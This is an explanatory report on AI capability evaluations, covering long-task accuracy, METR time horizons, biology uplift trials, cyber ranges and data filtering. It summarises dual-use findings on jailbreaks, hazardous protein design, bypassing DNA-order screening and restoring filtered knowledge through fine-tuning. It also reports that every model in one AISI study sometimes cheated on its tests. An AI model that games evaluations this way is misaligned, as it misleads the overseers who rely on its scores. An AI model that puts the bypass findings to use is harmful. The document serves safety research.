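Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have steered them towards getting the task right, or they may have relied less on their earlier answers, which did not appear in their written reasoning. Since most leading models now reason this way, self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025.

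In another experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and found the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few words without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, these results would require per-word accuracy of about 99.8% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, a difference too small to notice on single steps.

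These models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current limits. The task is also artificial. Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where several plans may be correct and an agent can undo some of its mistakes. In principle, a model can also add a list in parallel instead of word by word. An agent that could write a short program would get the total right every time, which is another reason to attribute a capability to a whole system rather than to the model alone. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be given all the information and the complete plan and fail because the task is long.

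### Combining two facts

Long tasks also require a model to put facts together. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. When a model answered both component questions correctly, it still failed the combined one about 40% of the time. This rate did not fall in larger models, although they answered more of the component questions correctly. Prompting a model to ask and answer the component questions itself lowered the rate.

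In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, so that the models could not have seen them combined before. The facts in each pair appeared in separate documents, for example that one fictional person is married to another and that the second was born in a certain city. When the models had to name the city where the first person's spouse was born immediately, they did no better than chance. When they could write out their reasoning, they usually succeeded. In later experiments, models could sometimes combine facts without written reasoning if they had learned one of them during ordinary pretraining.

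The addition task has a similar structure, since each step combines a retrieved number with a running total. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at only looking up numbers or only adding them than at doing both.

These older results are a poor guide to how well a current reasoning model combines facts, because the model can write down the first answer before looking for the second. The results still matter for tests of hazardous knowledge. A developer might find two harmless facts in a model but not the hazardous conclusion that follows from them. The model may never have stored that conclusion, and may work it out only when a task requires it.

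### Time horizons

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into countable steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR arrived at earlier figures. METR ran each model about eight times on every task, usually in the same scaffold, and then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t. If h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success declines, the curve can be written as:

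P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Suppose h is 40 hours and b is 1. The agent would succeed on half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 10 hours. These times measure how long the tasks take a person, and the agent often finishes much sooner.

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) was reporting horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR had few very long tasks left to test with, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

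METR's latest update, published in November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

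These figures are the best available summary of how far agents have come on long tasks, but they do not isolate the effect of length. The LessWrong post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy ones, such as a web search, while its long tasks also tend to need specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore gain a longer horizon by learning more, by making fewer mistakes, or both. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the number of steps, but the task they used has no economic value.

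The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

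The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the trend looks more trustworthy than any single model's horizon, and a developer who set a safety threshold at exactly 40 hours would be relying on a single model's horizon.

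A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged that all the original tasks involved software or research. The 2026 update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

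A week-long horizon in software does not necessarily mean that a model can carry out a week of laboratory work. Reward training works best where a program can check the answer, but an experiment may take days to reveal a mistake.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a yardstick that needs no tasks at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any reward training. Testers take N tokens of text that the model has not seen, find the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

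L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

L is the pretraining loss and perplexity is e^L, and lower is better for both. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, L is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's argument that perplexity would allow comparisons between developers and inform shared safety standards. Under these standards, developers would agree not to go beyond certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI also published the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and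 by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes these drawbacks.

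Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reward training. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a composite index of capability, while o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 142.5. The later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

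Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reward training, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. He would track loss alongside the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

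The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as one of the proposal's difficulties, and they themselves support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is still some of the clearest evidence that two models can be about equally good at predicting text but differ considerably in what they can do. Better use of the same knowledge over many steps explains only part of o1's advantage, because written reasoning also helps a model recall facts it already holds, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

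Loss is even less informative about any particular hazardous fact. Suppose a test text contains one million tokens, only one of which depends on the fact. If a model's probability for that token fell from 90% to 1%, its average loss would rise by ln(90) divided by one million, or about 0.0000045. That is roughly 5,000 times smaller than the yearly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026, so a developer could remove the fact and see no change in the loss curve.

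## How knowledge and task performance compare in biology and cybersecurity

To find out whether a model can help someone finish a dangerous task, testers have to set a similar task, which is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, a person or a robot has to carry out the model's instructions, and the result also depends on lab skill, equipment and living cells. In cybersecurity, a model can run commands itself, and it is often clear within seconds whether they worked.

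### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of how much models help people with laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters.

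The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed unneeded items.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, and chance easily explains the difference. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7%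 and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

Models seem to have helped people get started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step except the last one in the DNA assembly task.

How reassuring is this? Researchers often express uplift as a ratio:

U = (success rate with the model) / (success rate without it)

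For the three core tasks, U was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a trial meant to support a safety claim should show that U is below some limit that matters, such as a fivefold increase, because failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. The Active Site trial's interval excludes a fivefold effect but not a doubling, so by that standard it offers some reassurance about how much mid-2025 models helped novices. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

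The design of a trial can also limit how much a model can help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems with or without models. For one long virology problem, the researchers gave the novices the published paper that documents the system. The researchers note that this probably reduced the possible uplift, because finding the right paper is part of the work.

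### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

The models in the Active Site trial had done well on biology tests but gave participants little help, and the researchers suggested several reasons. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model.

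*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them.

In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, 56 of those requested the correct ones, and only 12 went on to make the right DNA. Many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces, so the drop from 56 to 12 may not mean that most of the failures happened during the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. Their counts divide the 77 participants as follows.

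| What happened in the DNA assembly task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a wrong combination of pieces or a wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable combination and method but failed | 17 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 |

Nearly two thirds of the people who requested materials and then failed had a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Based on the original count, the success rate at the bench had appeared to be 21%. If the other 31 people had also started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people in total would have finished instead of 12.

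That estimate is probably somewhat high. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those with a bad plan might have failed anyway. The counts also do not show that a model caused every bad choice, since a participant could have ignored good advice or left necessary information out of the prompt. But the conversations show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

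The trial supplied the sequences of all the pieces and of the two finished products, so a model could identify the right combination without recalling any rare fact. It needed to examine the sequences closely, applying a standard technique to data that a participant could paste into the conversation. A model could pass an exam on DNA assembly and still recommend the wrong pieces, so the errors do not show that the models lacked knowledge.

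Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but better advice would not have been enough for the 17 people who failed despite having a workable plan.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Those 17 people are the best evidence in the trial for an older argument that biological weapons are hard to make because the work requires tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skills that people have but cannot fully put into words. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that instructions were not enough in past weapons programmes, because much of the necessary skill belonged to experienced people and to teams that had worked together for years. If that is right, a model trained on every published protocol still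 cannot supply the skills that the protocols leave out.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Some is physical, such as a steady hand, some belongs to a group, and some is expert judgement that could be written down but hasn't been. They think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous outcome requires it. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. They estimate that learning to follow a protocol reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

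Their central claim is that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers. The Active Site participants are a better comparison because they had none. More than half of the 76 participants with only the internet grew cells to the required standard. Experts had expected this task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, so the result supports Jia and colleagues. But only five of the 76 completed all three core tasks. Skills that a beginner can learn individually can still be hard to combine,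 because small errors add up over a long task.

The trial cannot settle the main disagreement, which is over how much skill the easiest dangerous route requires. Researchers have good reasons not to describe that route in public, so outsiders can hardly check either side's view. The reanalysis does show that the trial's low success rate supports the tacit-knowledge argument much less than it first seemed to, because about half of the people who did not finish the DNA task had failed at something that requires no manual skill.

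### Biology tasks on a computer

Testers can remove manual skill from the comparison by setting tasks done entirely on a computer. ABC-Bench, the source of the robot experiment described earlier, has three such tasks. They test whether an agent can design DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, write a program for a laboratory robot, and get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers use to detect dangerous sequences.

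Liu and colleagues compared eight models with biologists who had doctorates or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming. The biologists could not use AI and had up to five hours for each task. They averaged 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on the screening task and 0.20 on the robot program. Every model beat the median biologist on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design in all ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same on the robot program.

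The biologists would probably have narrowed the gap with more time or help from a professional programmer, since some of their errors were in their code. The three successful robot runs are stronger evidence because they were judged by whether the DNA came out right. But they covered only one standard technique, and a person loaded the robot.

The models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method, so they had to devise one. They could search the web, so missing facts don't explain the result. The comparison is incomplete because GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are among the most capable models, refused the task every time and are left out of the scores.

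*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a more specialised kind of design. The researchers gave 15 models 30 scenarios, each of which asked for a change to a protein that would make it more hazardous in some respect. They checked each proposal without making the protein, by comparing it with 187,695 published laboratory measurements that they hid from the models.

For each proposed change, they took the measured effect R, arranged so that a higher number means more danger, and compared it with the average μ and standard deviation σ of all the changes measured in the same experiment:

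z = (R − μ) / σ

A model's score is roughly the average z of its three preferred changes, weighted by its stated confidence in each, so an average change would score 0. Without tools, the models together scored 0.359, and 21.4% of their designs were in the most dangerous tenth, compared with 10% expected from random choice. With specialised biological software and up to four rounds of revision, the score rose to 0.475 and that share rose to 23.5%.

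So the models had some ability to design hazardous changes from their internal knowledge alone, and access to tools improved it modestly. The share of extreme designs hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from replacing poor proposals with better ones. Wang and colleagues also tested repeated revision without the tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the benefit of the tools from that of extra attempts. The published measurements may also have been in the models' training data, though the researchers argue that the models did more than repeat well-known changes, and they include an analysis of memorisation. Even a high score reflects only one measured property of one protein, which is far from a working weapon.

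### Separating knowledge from planning

Neither benchmark measures a model's stored knowledge and its planning separately. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, using a set of tests called VENOM. It covers drugs, weapons and financial fraud instead of biology, but its design is relevant to any hazardous subject.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. When GPT-4 judged the answers, older models such as GPT-3.5 seemed to answer nearly every request in a standard harmful set once jailbroken. This led the researchers to ask whether those models had learned that much about crime or were writing convincing nonsense.

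To test knowledge, Yan and colleagues wrote questions based on manuals and underground forums. GPT-4o's open answers contained about 24% of the expected keywords. It scored 55% on multiple-choice questions, which counted as correct only if it chose the right option three times, with the options in a different order each time. Guessing would score about 1.6%. On true-or-false questions it scored 65%, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o therefore recognised far more than it could produce, and its knowledge was much patchier than the jailbreak results had suggested. Judging models also tended to rate answers with menacing language as dangerous, whether or not the content was accurate.

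To test planning, the researchers rewrote 50 harmful requests as 150 harmless tasks that were supposed to have the same structure, because refusals of the original requests would have hidden the models' ability to plan. Another model then rated the resulting plans for completeness and logic. The researchers concluded that mainstream models often lacked a strong ability to apply criminal knowledge coherently.

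The planning test's main weakness is that it rewrites harmful tasks as harmless ones. In the paper's example, destroying humanity becomes getting rid of pests. A good plan for pest control shows that a model can put steps in order, but it leaves out most of what would make the harmful task difficult, including the victims' resistance. The test is therefore better at detecting a general inability to plan than at showing that a model could plan a particular crime. The scores are also mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

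### Simulated laboratory work

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an exploratory evaluation by Sequitur Research that tests longer stretches of laboratory work in simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a two-stage assessment to confirm its initial findings, which would take several weeks at a real bench. With no further guidance after the start, the model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data. Turner (2026) quotes the passage on this evaluation at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

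This evaluation covers nearly all the parts of a long task in one exercise, which no question test does. It also assumes a well-resourced, advanced facility, so it is closer to a professional laboratory's situation than to the Active Site novices'. A simulation can only go wrong in ways its designers thought of. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI has not yet decided what result in the simulated laboratory would indicate a worrying amount of uplift.

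The system card also reports a test in which two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to suggest new biological threats. They judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. The prompts imitated someone without specialist knowledge, so an expert who guided the model more closely might have got further. Still, their judgment is consistent with the ABC-Bench result on the screening task and with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas. In each case, the model had access to the facts but had difficulty making something new out of them.

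### Security questions and single challenges

Models used to show a similar gap in cybersecurity. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a period when models could reason about basic weaknesses in login systems and web applications but consistently failed expert-designed practical challenges. Many people concluded that AI-driven attacks were far off.

WMDP's security questions are no longer very informative about the strongest models, and Grok 4.6 did worse on hands-on tests than on those questions. Single challenges, in which a model must find and exploit one weakness in a self-contained system, remained informative for longer. The technology site The Decoder reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for tasks at "expert" level, the hardest of its four levels. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% on average, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%,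 GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. All leading models have solved every basic task since at least February 2026.

AISI also calculates time horizons for its challenges. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the 80% horizon of the best models doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than this trend. On the six challenges that would take a person eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. AISI had no challenges long enough to show where these models would start to fail.

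However, a high score on a single challenge may reflect memory, because descriptions of known software flaws circulate widely and a model may have read how to exploit the one in the test. OpenAI faced this problem when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra still took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which it cannot have memorised from a published description. These results come from a special-access version that ordinary users do not get.

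The news site Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, according to the model's September 2026 system card. According to the card, the model can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on well-protected systems without human guidance.

### Attacks on whole networks

A real attack on a company requires many such steps in a row. To test whether a model can complete a whole sequence, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

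In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview did better on single challenges than on ranges. It never failed on the longest single challenges, but it completed the range called The Last Ones in only 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed that range in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Small differences in the success rate per step could produce these results. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model that finishes 60% of the time would need to succeed at each step 98.4% of the time, and one that finishes 30% of the time would need 96.3%. Two models that perform almost the same on single challenges could therefore differ by a factor of two on a whole network.

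Results from open-weight models show how hard it is to explain why a model fails on a cyber range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single challenges. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and its average result was about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro dropped further, from comparable to Opus 4.5 on single challenges to worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

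AISI writes that the record of completed steps does not show why a model stalls. The model may lack the security skill for one particular step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. Testers could distinguish these explanations by restarting the model just after the step where it stopped. If it then completed the remaining steps, that one step was probably the obstacle. If it kept stalling soon after each restart, the problem would be more general.

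By December 2026 the best models had moved well beyond these ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute has built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had been through a security review. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no planted route for the attacker to find, so a model has to discover a way in that the designers did not know about.

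GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

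Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An alert defender might notice an intruder in far less than five hours. The head start also makes it harder to judge how well secured a network could be before the model would fail to break in from outside. It probably does not explain the difference between the models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had it too.

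Models also take shortcuts in these evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a separate AISI study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which sometimes used workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. Some shortcuts, such as finding the hidden answer in a file the testers left accessible, make the score overstate the model's skill. With others, such as getting in by an unexpected route, testers learn something about what the model could do to a real network, where an attacker has no rules to follow.

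### What the models were missing

Few of these failures can be traced to a fact that a model had not stored. VENOM is the closest case because it measured missing knowledge directly, but the models it tested are now old. In the DNA task, the models had the relevant data but misapplied a standard technique. On the ranges, GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked some security knowledge that GPT-6 Astra has, but a list of completed steps is not enough to determine whether it did.

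Gaps in execution have closed fastest, especially in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and less than eight months later two models were getting through a hardened network in every completed run. Biology shows no comparable jump. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. This may be partly because the tests leave little room for improvement, as with the perfect scores on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks. But models are still weak at devising new methods and new threats, and it isn't clear that recalling facts better or making fewer mistakes would fix this.

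It is also uncertain how much the better advice of 2026 models would help a novice in the lab, where mistakes take longer to discover than in a simulated network. An agent that types a wrong command into such a network usually sees an error message at once and can try something else. A participant in the Active Site trial who had joined the wrong pieces of DNA had to grow and purify the product, then wait up to a day for the sequencing results, before discovering the mistake.

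## When a model can do the task without having stored the facts

A model that has not stored a fact can still use it if the user puts it in the prompt, if the model finds it with a search tool, or if the model works it out from other knowledge. To put a fact in the prompt, someone has to know which document the task needs, as Liu and colleagues did when they gave o4-mini-high the instructions for the DNA kit. To find a fact by searching, the model has to identify what information is missing and pick out the answer from the results. A model that works a fact out needs no document that states it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found two software flaws that nobody had reported, so it must have relied on the code and on general knowledge of security.

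To test any of these routes, researchers need a model that really lacks the facts. Filtering the training data is a more reliable way to produce such a model than unlearning.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* reports the clearest test of the prompt route, using models that never saw most of the relevant text. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to WMDP. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

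The researchers then tested whether a filtered model could use the missing information when given it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed facts when given a paragraph that contained them. But this is a very short task, and a user who already has the right abstract hardly needs a model to answer the question. The researchers had not trained these models to act as chatbots or agents, so the experiment could not show whether a filtered model would finish a long task with access to a library of papers.

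Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied text. It trains small additions to the weights that scramble the model's hidden states whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted both questions it had to answer from memory and questions that came with the abstract. However, no model in the study resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

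### How long a filtered model stays ignorant

Anyone who has a model's weights can also use fine-tuning to put back the facts that filtering removed. The model then has the facts stored, but this possibility still limits how long filtering can protect an open-weight model.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

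This resistance is impressive compared with that of other methods, but it is cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers suspect that collecting the text would be harder, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

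Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The larger models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while their predictions for other proteins stayed almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. An attacker would have much less trouble getting the data here, because the sequences come from a public database.

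Other researchers have tried to improve on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a model can learn from a short passage in an otherwise harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead concentrates knowledge of a subject in weights that the developer can later delete. This removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

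Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. At about one billion weights, the model had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone.

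That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining. The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens is also far less than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies measured different things, which may explain much of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, well before it can answer medical questions.

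### Facts found with search tools

Two 2026 studies gave search tools to models that had gone through unlearning, and the scores moved in opposite directions. Neither used hazardous facts.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a small Qwen3 model forget facts about 100 famous people and, in a separate experiment, the contents of the Harry Potter books. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct answer's wording each contained. The figures below are for an unlearning method that treats correct answers as examples to avoid.

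| Facts tested | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| Famous people | After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Harry Potter | Original | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| Harry Potter | After unlearning | 9.7 | 29.8 |

With tools, the unlearned model scored higher on the famous people than the original did without them. But tools also helped the original, so it is fairer to compare the models under the same conditions. For the famous people, unlearning lowered the score by 13.1 points without tools and 6.0 points with them. For Harry Potter, the drop was 28.2 points without tools and 13.5 with them. In both cases, tools made up for slightly more than half of the loss.

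The models also searched more often after unlearning. Chen and colleagues then tried to train this behaviour away by penalising the model for searching for the forgotten facts or revealing them. The score with tools fell from 68.6 to 47.5 for the famous people and from 29.8 to 15.8 for Harry Potter, while the model mostly kept its ability to use tools for other purposes. But the training used simulated settings and a limited set of tools, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can give it different ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still leak facts when given tools unlike those in training.

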